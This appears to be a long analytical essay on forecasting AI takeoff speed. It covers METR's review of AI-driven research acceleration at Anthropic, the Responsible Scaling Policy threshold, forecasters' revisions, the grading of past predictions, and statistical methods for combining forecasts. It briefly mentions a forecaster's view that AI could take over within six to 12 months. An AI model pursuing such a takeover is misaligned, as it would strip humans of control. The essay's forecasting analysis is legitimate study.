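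For example, METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Knowing why would be valuable to modellers, because formal models give different answers on whether scarce compute for experiments would stop an intelligence explosion. METR changed its mind about several bottlenecks as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. The finding also covers only a year, and a chip supply that is sufficient when research runs at twice its old pace could still severely constrain research at ten times the old pace.

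*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. Mowshowitz would like Congress to see the full report, and endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A confidential review by a second group of experts would also help forecasters, and would reveal less to Anthropic's rivals than full publication.

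### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic had already decided how much acceleration should count as a warning. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safety measures that it plans to take as its models become more capable. Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, which defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" by two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
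2. AI's automation of that research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

By the time it reaches this threshold, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development.

METR (2026) had already found problems with how Anthropic assessed itself. In a May 2026 review of the company's February risk report, METR objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to a staff survey question as a negative one. METR recommended a larger sample, more detailed answer options and other kinds of evidence.

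In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic claimed that AI had sped up its research substantially, though by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this conclusion than before because its most concrete tests had started to saturate. The models were doing so well that the tests no longer registered much of their improvement.

The private version of the report was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was plausible "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". With uncertainty this large, 1.97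 is no real evidence that Anthropic was below its threshold. KSL quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

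In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra concluded that the company appeared to have crossed it already. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and didn't see the unredacted report. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic then said in another filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models. It was still evaluating what this meant for its policies.

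Some of this disagreement is about what to compare. Benzinga describes the August claim as comparing Anthropic's research with the same research without AI, whereas the policy's first condition compares present progress with past progress. METR's central estimates are that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and that total progress is twice as fast as before. Anthropic could therefore cross the threshold while truthfully denying that AI had doubled its pace.

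There is also some room to argue that Anthropic hasn't crossed the threshold. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of past progress, and METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If an earlier period was faster, the ratio would be lower. But the threshold requires only that the company expect a doubling and that AI be a plausible cause, which is easier to establish than that AI has doubled the pace of progress.

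### Who changed their forecasts

The AI Futures Project made some of the largest revisions. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher is now 2027, three years earlier than before, and his colleagues also expect one that year unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Because both milestones could fall within the same year, they are predicting a fast takeoff as well as an early one.

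According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that has now occurred. If METR is right, AI is accelerating research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues had come to regard as too aggressive. They call METR's report the largest influence on their new forecast, but not the only one.

Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong, and that the report makes him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. This follows from his statement in April that a labour acceleration of 4 would make him expect an automated coder much sooner. METR's central estimates imply about 3.5 under his formula. Because he said in advance what would change his mind, his revision is harder to dismiss as a reaction to alarming headlines.

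Shlegeris now puts the chance that companies will build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. Christiano, who gave three days of talks after the report came out, thinks very rapid progress could come soon and that AI could take over within six to 12 months. He wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

These revisions are reactions to the same report, so they shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence. The forecasters also talk to one another. Greenblatt helped Cotra with her modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her essay. If METR misread Anthropic's data, all of them have probably moved too far in the same direction.

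### Had insiders already said it?

Mowshowitz changed his view only slightly. He objects that people at Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months, and that anyone who needed METR's confirmation should have changed their forecast much earlier. He asks what people had expected a report from inside Anthropic to conclude.

He has a strong case on the size of the acceleration. The company had published estimates of at least 1.5 and of 1.7 in its system cards before METR reported 1.9, so a forecaster who believed them had little reason to be surprised. METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration, which means that anyone who assumed the company was exaggerating to impress investors would have adjusted its estimates in the wrong direction.

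But insiders had given outsiders many other numbers, from Amodei's 15–20% in February to the 12-fold gain staff reported in October. These figures measure different things, and outsiders could not tell which best reflected the pace of AI progress. METR's work suggests that the company's formal estimates were about right or slightly low, and that a forecaster should not treat staff productivity as a measure of the pace of progress.

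The usual reply to Mowshowitz is that checked evidence deserves more weight than testimony. METR could compare claims with records, and it doesn't profit if investors think Anthropic is growing quickly. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it had to change its mind. That makes its finding more persuasive, because investigators who find what they expected may have overlooked evidence against it. Tadepalli's check is persuasive for the same reason.

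The reply would be stronger if the public could check the evidence too. METR examined Anthropic's claims, but most readers have to trust METR's account of what it found. For them, the report is mostly better testimony, because METR has less to gain and a broader view than a single employee. It deserves more weight than the company's own statements but less than a dataset that other researchers could analyse.

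How much a forecaster should have updated also depends on their earlier estimate. Someone who expected a speed-up of 1.2 needed a much larger correction than someone who already believed the system cards. Mowshowitz still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project does, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. His objection is best taken as advice for the next time a lab publishes a careful estimate of its own pace that no outsider has checked yet.

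### What a doubled pace leaves open

The investigation covered only Anthropic. OpenAI and Google may use AI differently in their research, or may have sped up earlier or later. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers is a reason not to assume the whole industry has doubled its pace.

AECI also favours tasks that are easy to check, such as coding problems with a correct answer. AI could be improving more slowly at skills that may limit takeoff, such as managing a long project or judging which research question matters. But benchmarks can also miss progress. METR points out that AI's scores in mathematics haven't sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems, according to Rodriguez.

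According to McCandlish's summary of METR's conclusions, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR therefore could not have observed a fully automated lab at Anthropic, however much access it had. Its report does offer evidence about how AI assistance affects research, which modellers can use to set the starting point of a simulation.

It also doesn't show that the acceleration will lead to further acceleration. Naam argues that the feedback is too weak for that, and he could be right even if the pace has doubled, because a single large gain from AI can double the pace of progress without making the next gain any larger. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year assumes instead that each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner.

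METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, and lists this as a reason it may have underestimated the acceleration. If METR repeated the measurement in October 2027, a forecaster could begin to tell whether the acceleration is compounding. A pace still twice the old one would suggest that growing help from AI was only just offsetting the rising difficulty of new improvements. If the pace had reached four times the old one without faster growth in compute or staff, that would be much stronger evidence of compounding.

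## How past forecasts from both sources turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of takeoff speed until a takeoff has happened. But insiders and modellers have also made shorter-range forecasts, most of them in 2025, and the target dates for several have now passed.

### What the labs expected

Amodei made the best known of these forecasts in an interview in March 2025. He thought AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve.

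He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant everybody's, he was badly wrong. Six months later, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F, citing surveys suggesting that AI wrote about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) charitably interprets Amodei's forecast as being only about Anthropic. A little over seven months after the forecast, Redwood estimated that AI wrote roughly half of the code Anthropic merged, and about 90% on a minority of teams. Amodei had told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood judged the forecast false. Its estimate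 rests partly on private conversations with employees, but it would have to be very wrong for the forecast to be true.

This result counts against Amodei, but only a little. Redwood reads his range as a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for failure. A forecaster who had given failure an 80% chance would have beaten him by log₂(0.80/0.35), or about 1.2 bits, where one bit means giving twice as much probability to what happened. Redwood claims an advantage of a little over one bit for its own scepticism. It would take several such results to show who forecasts better.

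Redwood also guessed that reaching 90% would take nine to 15 months. In May 2026, the 14th month, Anthropic put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80%. So Amodei was right that the share would rise, but he probably underestimated the time needed by a factor of two or more.

Anthropic made a much bolder forecast in the same month, in its recommendations for the US government's AI Action Plan. It expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant AI that can match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work on its own for days or weeks, use every interface a person uses for digital work, and operate physical equipment through a computer.

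By early November 2026 this had not happened, though the forecast still had a few months to run. METR had just concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and AI of the kind Anthropic described surely could. Other parts of Anthropic's definition look closer to being met, since AI has begun to solve famous open problems in mathematics. But Anthropic gave no test for "most disciplines", so in early 2027 the company and a critic could disagree in good faith about whether the forecast came true. Redwood worried in 2025 that Anthropic would be slow to admit a miss. Redwood's own post gave a median of about the start of 2032 for full automation of research engineering at the leading company. Given METR's findings, that forecast may turn out to be further off than Anthropic's.

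OpenAI's best-known forecast was a goal. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and he admitted that it might fail. OpenAI declared the first goal met on time, which is some evidence that its leaders could predict its progress a year ahead. However, OpenAI could direct its staff towards the goal, and it also decided what counted as an intern and judged the result itself. People still often had to step in on the longer tasks, so anyone who expected an intern to finish a day's work without help would say that OpenAI missed the goal.

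Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened in the 18 months up to October 2026 and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Most of what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. This finding is useful for correcting a forecast date, but it can't correct a forecast of takeoff speed. Suppose a lab leader expects full automation in two years and superintelligence in three. The gap between them grows from one year to two if everything takes twice as long as the leader thinks, but stays at one year if everything comes two years late.

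### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his co-authors included many numerical predictions in their scenario, which makes it easier to score than most forecasts. They scored it themselves in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and concluded that progress on quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
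| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The benchmark was the clearest miss. The best score had been 72%, so the authors expected a gain of 13 points and got 2.5.

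On other measures, the grade depends on choices another judge might have made differently. METR's 80% time horizon, for example, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph the authors had published, which contained an error. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, mostly because seven of them concerned compute, which had roughly kept to schedule. The authors think compute is a less central sign of progress than AI's abilities, which seems right. Their choice also lowered their own score, so they were not grading themselves generously.

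The measure closest to takeoff, AI's speed-up of software progress, scored very badly. One of the graders explained at Second Thoughts that the low score came mostly from a correction to the starting estimate, not from slow growth. The scenario predates the results of METR's first trial, and the AI Futures Project later decided that its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025 had been too high. Suppose you predict that the speed-up will rise from 1.2 to 1.5 times in a year, then decide that it actually began at 1.05 and has risen to 1.2. The measured pace of progress is zero because the speed-up has only reached your predicted starting point, even though the gain from AI has quadrupled from 5% to 20%.

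In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, with about 75% as its working figure. At that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Part of the change from the earlier grade may come from a change in method. The project dropped the old benchmark and compute predictions, including the scenario's clear miss on SWE-bench, and graded AI's help inside the labs separately from its help to the public. It also recorded new misses, including that China had not consolidated its AI companies by mid-2026 as predicted and that the leading labs' security was worse than predicted.

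METR's report on Anthropic suggests that AI's effect on the speed of software progress, which had one of the worst scores in early 2026, was ahead of the scenario by the autumn. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario has AI making software progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, and the first grading gives 1.9 times for the end of the year. METR's central estimates imply that AI made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast by October, which Greenblatt's formula converts into software progress about 2 times as fast. But METR's full range, converted the same way, runs from 1.3 to 2.7 times, so AI could still be behind the scenario or already far ahead of it.

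These percentages don't measure how accurate the authors' actual beliefs were. The team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years for takeoff, but their medians were later. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the coder would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028. Lifland, one of the scenario's main authors, had a median of 2030, so by this measure progress was slower than in the scenario but faster than his median implied.

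The grades also provide no evidence about takeoff speed. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The authors calculated that at 65% of the pace this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, so the takeoff would last about a year and a half instead of one year. The extra half year comes only from applying the slower pace to the whole timeline. Progress on coding benchmarks in 2025 could be slow for reasons unrelated to the speed of fully automated research.

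Older models missed by more. Cotra's 2020 model of when transformative AI would arrive was close on company spending and the price of computing, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. The true rate was nearer 200%, according to a later review by Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*. Over five years, algorithms would become 3.7 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of one old image-recognition task where researchers had already found most of the easy gains. She had said she was less sure of the rate of algorithmic progress than of any other input.

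### What outside panels expected

Outsiders have made more forecasts that somebody else can score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI then achieved.

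| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

This wasn't general caution about technology, because the same people expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Across all subjects, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much better than most individuals' forecasts but still didn't beat that rule.

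The Institute's newer panel has made similar mistakes. In a survey in November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on a coding benchmark called LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That was about five years early, but a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the experts had forecast about two solved in 2026 and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had already solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one.

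In the spring of 2026 the panel also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, with medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a value of three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Specialists outside the panels also underestimated the pace of progress, including Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by at most 1.3 times in 2026.

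Outsiders' forecasts have clearly been too slow over three or four years, but their record over a single year is mixed, and the results for 2025 don't support simply making every outsider's forecast faster. Respondents to another survey expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88% by the end of 2025, and it was 81%. But they expected AI companies to earn only about half of what the companies did. Epoch AI also discussed forecasters who overshot on benchmarks in its review of forecasts for 2025, and thought that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much because of it.

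### The pilot study on acceleration

Only one of these surveys asked directly about the pace of progress. METR (2025) and the Institute asked eight people with experience in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters how likely it was that progress would accelerate threefold before 2029. The survey measured progress by growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

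The acceleration counts if effective compute grows by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it grew tenfold a year in those six years, a millionfold in all, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI would first beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, at 20.5%. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought the acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. This last disagreement is about takeoff itself. Even with AI that could replace researchers, the experts weren't sure that AI progress would go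 three times as fast, whereas Chan and colleagues' calculation gives a tenfold acceleration within a year and a half.

METR's finding that Anthropic has doubled its pace makes 8% look low, but the question is still far from settled. Progress has to average three times the old pace over two years, so if the field moved at twice the old pace in the first year, it would have to move at four times the old pace in the second. METR also measured one company against its own progress in 2024 and 2025, while the survey compares the best models from any company with an earlier period.

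Eighteen people are too few to represent experts or superforecasters in general, and their forecasts on some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The two groups may also have understood the question differently. Most of the experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI would by then match people at nearly everything, while the superforecasters were split on whether it meant that.

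### Why the record is thin

These results are weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests, because most of the questions about AI resolved in the same short period of fast progress. Anyone who habitually expects rapid change would have done well on nearly all of them, and anyone who expects slow change would have done badly. If the results have a correlation of 0.3, ten questions test a forecaster's general optimism about as well as 2.7 unrelated ones. Todd's finding that company leaders beat superforecasters could mean that the leaders knew more, or that they had a reason to predict fast progress and it happened to occur.

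Revising a forecast doesn't add to a forecaster's track record. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The change shows that he responds to evidence, but nobody can say yet which date was better.

Self-grading is also a problem, even with a formal panel. The Forecasting Research Institute will count AI as having reached general intelligence when most of its own panel agrees that it has. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* criticises a related question, which asked members to predict what share of the panel would later choose a given scenario. Someone who is 51% sure that the share will be 30% and someone who is 99% sure both answer 30%, so a reader can't treat the answer as a probability.

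People also remember forecasts because they were bold or came true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the "loudest public predictions" about AI, had settled five by September 2026 and counted one as a hit. The misses included Amodei's 90% forecast and Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, by another reviewer, called Musk's forecast only "mostly false" because AI is far better at some things than at others. Even if the five were a random sample, one hit would be statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

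Selection can also favour forecasts that succeeded. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises a 2021 blog post in which Kokotajlo described the next five years of AI. It jokes that "He got it all right", then lists some misses, such as a wave of AI propaganda that didn't come. The post does seem remarkably good, but Astral Codex Ten belongs to Alexander, Kokotajlo's co-author, and few people reread the 2021 forecasts that failed. It's also hard to credit the post's success to insider judgement or formal modelling, since Kokotajlo wrote it before he worked at OpenAI and without a formal model of takeoff.

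The Institute's tournament comes closest to testing whether success on short-range questions carries over to larger ones. Correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risk of human extinction and other long-term dangers were close to zero. Track records are even less help in judging forecasts of takeoff speed, because every resolved forecast covers a period when people still directed the research. Someone could predict each benchmark correctly until the month of full automation by extending the trends, and still have no evidence about whether the returns to research stay high enough for progress to keep accelerating.

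## Methods for combining insider judgement with models

No track record shows whether insiders or modellers forecast takeoff speed better, so a forecaster who wants to use both needs a rule for combining their forecasts. Statisticians and psychologists have developed several. All of them require forecasts of the same quantity, so the forecaster first has to convert reported productivity gains into an estimate of how much they speed up AI progress.

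### Weighting by past accuracy

Bates and Granger (1969) averaged two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, giving more weight to the set with smaller past errors. They found that the average could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone, because the errors partly cancelled.

Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the model's errors, σ₂ that of the insiders' errors, and ρ the correlation between the two. The combined forecast is most accurate when the model gets this weight:

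w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

A weighted average gives the formal model's forecast a weight of w and the insiders' forecast a weight of 1 − w. If their errors are uncorrelated, a source whose errors are half as large gets four times the weight.

In an invented example, a model estimates that AI progress is now 1.2 times as fast as it would be without AI, and insiders estimate 1.75 times. We average the logarithms of these estimates because they are multiples. The model's error has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale, so there is about a two-thirds chance that the true value is within a factor of 1.22 of the model's estimate. The insiders' error has a standard deviation of 0.4, which corresponds to a factor of 1.49.

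| Correlation of errors | Weight on the model | Weight on the insiders | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.29 times |
| 0.3 | 0.895 | 0.105 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 times |
| 0.7 | 1.18 | −0.18 | 1.12 times |

Insiders get no weight at a correlation of 0.5 because their errors are twice as large as the model's. Whenever the model is too high by some amount, the insiders are on average too high by the same amount, so their estimate is equivalent to the model's plus unrelated noise. In general, the less accurate source loses all its weight when the correlation reaches σ₁/σ₂, the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger.

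Above that point, the best weight for the insider estimate is negative. Insiders then tend to make the same errors as the model, only larger, so an insider estimate far above the model's suggests that both are too high. Few forecasters would trust a guessed correlation enough to use a negative weight.

The formula also assumes that neither source is biased. *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that the combined forecast is unbiased if the individual forecasts are unbiased and the size of their errors is stable over time. Lab staff probably overstate how much AI helps them, and averaging reduces that bias without removing it. If insider estimates like the 1.75 were typically 1.3 times the true value, giving them a weight of 0.2 would make the combined estimate about 5% too high, and a weight of 0.5 would make it about 14% too high. Correcting the insiders' estimate first would be better,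 but nobody knows how large the correction should be.

The larger problem for takeoff speed is that there are no past errors. Bates and Granger could calculate σ₁ and σ₂ from the passenger numbers, but a takeoff forecaster has to guess them. The 0.895 in the table is therefore only as reliable as the three guesses used to calculate it, however precise it looks.

### Why equal weights often win

Even with plenty of past data, a plain average of forecasts often beats weights that are optimal in theory. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes a 2004 comparison by James Stock and Mark Watson in which the best weighting schemes were often those that adapted to the data little or not at all.

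The usual explanation for why equal weights often beat estimated ones, from Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis, is that estimating the weights adds error. If the best weights are close to equal, that error can reduce accuracy by more than the better weights improve it. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites a related result by Graham Elliott, who calculated the largest possible gain from optimal weights and found that it is often small enough for estimation error to outweigh it. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights must be surprisingly far apart before the difference in accuracy means much.

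In this invented example, the errors are uncorrelated and we know that one source is twice as precise as the other, but we might be mistaken about which one. The table gives the standard deviation of the combined error.

| Weights | If the model is more precise | If the insiders are more precise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on the model, 0.2 on the insiders | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 on each | 0.22 | 0.22 |

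The unequal weights reduce squared error a little if the model is the more precise source, but increase it a lot if it isn't. Their expected squared error is therefore lower than that of equal weights only if we are more than 75% sure that the model is more precise. For the present speed-up, someone might become that sure by comparing benchmark data with staff polls. It is hard to see how anyone could for the speed after full automation.

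Equal weights can also be a mistake. In the example, the model alone has a standard deviation of 0.2, so if it really is more precise than the insiders, giving them equal weight makes the forecast slightly worse. With uncorrelated errors, an equal average beats the better source only if the other source's errors are less than about 1.7 times as large.

The best-known evidence for an equal split between a model and a person comes from *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990). Blattberg and Hoch studied five business forecasting problems, including predicting catalogue sales of fashion items. In every case, combining a simple statistical model with the manager's forecast beat both of them. On average, the combination explained nine percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two, a 16% improvement. They concluded that "50% model +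 50% manager" was a reasonable rule of thumb.

The managers in Blattberg and Hoch's study had watched many earlier products sell or fail, and the models were fitted to past sales. Giving judgement and models equal weight works well when both are informative and make different errors. In takeoff forecasting, both may offer little information about the period after full automation, and they draw on some of the same data.

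### Pooling probabilities

Many forecasts of takeoff are probabilities, such as the chance of superintelligence within a year of full automation. Suppose a model gives 1% and an insider gives 50%. A linear pool averages the probabilities, which gives 25.5%. A logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds. The odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, so the pooled odds are about 1 to 9.9, or a probability of 9.1%.

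The two results differ by almost a factor of three because the methods make different assumptions. The linear pool suits cases where one source is right and we can't tell which. If we think the model and the insider are equally likely to be right, our probability is 25.5%. The logarithmic pool treats each forecast as a summary of evidence and averages the strength of that evidence. Going from 50% to 1% takes very strong evidence, so the model's forecast greatly lowers the combined probability.

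The logarithmic pool has the advantage of giving the same forecast whether we update on shared evidence before or after pooling. Suppose both sources learn of a result that is four times as likely if takeoff will be fast. The model moves from 1% to 3.9% and the insider from 50% to 80%. Their logarithmic pool is 29% in either order, but the linear pool is 42% if we update first and 58% if we pool first.

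The weakness of a logarithmic pool is that if one forecast gives an outcome zero probability, the pool does too, whatever the other forecast is. This matters for takeoff because a model's structure can rule out an outcome. In the version of Greenblatt's formula in which labour is a poor substitute for compute, AI progress can never quite reach twice its old pace, however fast the staff become. That version gives a doubling zero probability, and a logarithmic pool would keep it at zero even if every insider reported that the doubling had already happened. Anyone who uses this pool should first adjust the model's forecast to allow for the chance that its structure is wrong.

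Forecasts that give a range of possible speeds can be combined by averaging either the ends of the ranges or the probabilities. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes one expert who is 90% sure that an answer is between 0 and 1, and another who is 90% sure that it is between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which is just as narrow as either range, though both experts consider it very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities leaves half of the total near each expert's answer, so the combined forecast has two peaks.

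A combined forecast of how many years takeoff will last should have two peaks when the forecasters disagree because of an unsettled question about how the world works. For example, if small experiments can replace large ones, scarce compute may hardly slow an automated lab, but if they can't, it may slow the lab a great deal. The truth is then probably near one of the peaks, and someone who planned for the midpoint between them would be prepared for neither. A value in the middle makes more sense when the forecasters are making imprecise estimates of the same thing, as when two teams estimate this year's pace of progress from different benchmarks.

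Asking for ranges also improves single-number forecasts. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, but the median of their combined probability distributions was close to 200. Across 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging medians gave errors about 1.46 times as large as combining the full distributions with equal weights. If a poll asks lab staff for only one number, their forecasts can't be combined this way.

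### Treating testimony as evidence

An insider's statement doesn't have to enter an average at all. A forecaster can start from a probability that a model supplies, then ask how much more likely the insider would be to make the statement if takeoff were going to be fast. Bayes' rule gives the result:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if takeoff is fast / chance of the report if it is slow)

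Suppose the model gives a fast takeoff a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4. Insiders then say they expect one. The forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance they would say this if a fast takeoff were coming, and still a 60% chance if it weren't, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join a lab. The forecaster therefore multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the probability to 27%.

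Suppose instead that outside auditors find in a lab's records that its rate of algorithmic progress keeps rising while its staff and chips stay constant. The forecaster gives this finding an 80% probability if takeoff will be fast and 10% if it will be slow. The odds of fast takeoff rise eightfold to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. The finding is stronger evidence than the insiders' report because it is much less likely if takeoff will be slow, though it is also slightly less likely if takeoff will be fast.

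The same reasoning applies if insiders don't predict a fast takeoff. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they stay silent when one is coming and a 40% chance when it isn't. Their silence would then cut the odds of a fast takeoff to a quarter of their previous value, lowering the probability from 20% to 6%. When people would raise the alarm in most circumstances, their silence is much more informative than their alarm, which tells us little.

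The weight of a prediction also depends on who makes it. A forecaster might think that a lab researcher who has long argued in public for a slow takeoff would have only a 30% chance of predicting a fast one if it were coming, and a 5% chance if it were not. If that researcher did predict a fast takeoff, the forecaster's probability of one would rise to 60%, more than twice the figure an ordinary report would produce.

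The main risk is counting repeated reports as independent evidence. If ten insiders each make the ordinary report and the forecaster multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times, the probability rises from 20% to 94%. But if the insiders' errors are correlated enough that their ten opinions are worth only 2.7 independent ones, the probability should rise to only about 43%.

This method can use evidence that cannot be averaged, such as a resignation or a signature on an open letter. It also requires the forecaster to state how insiders would behave if they were wrong, which is usually what people disagree about. For example, Mowshowitz and his critics disagreed over how much METR's report added to what Anthropic's staff had already said, and each side could have expressed its view as two percentages.

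The percentages are still guesses. If the 60% in the first example were 30%, the insiders' report would raise the probability to 43%. If it were 80%, the report would raise it to only 22%. It is also hard to find evidence about takeoff that deserves a ratio like eight to one. METR's finding that Anthropic has doubled its pace is much less decisive than the imaginary audit, because the pace could also double in a world where the feedback soon fades.

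### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to find weights when the main question has no past outcomes. Analysts have used his Classical Model to estimate how fast ice sheets will melt and how dangerous a volcano on Montserrat was during a years-long eruption. Experts answer the main question along with calibration questions from their own field. They don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analyst does or soon will.

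For each question, an expert usually gives a median and a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the truth. The first score, statistical accuracy, measures how plausible the results would be if the expert's probabilities were right. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe it roughly as the chance that a good forecaster would miss as often as the expert did. A good forecaster has about a 7% chance of missing at least three of ten ranges, and about a one in 110,000 chance of missing at least seven.

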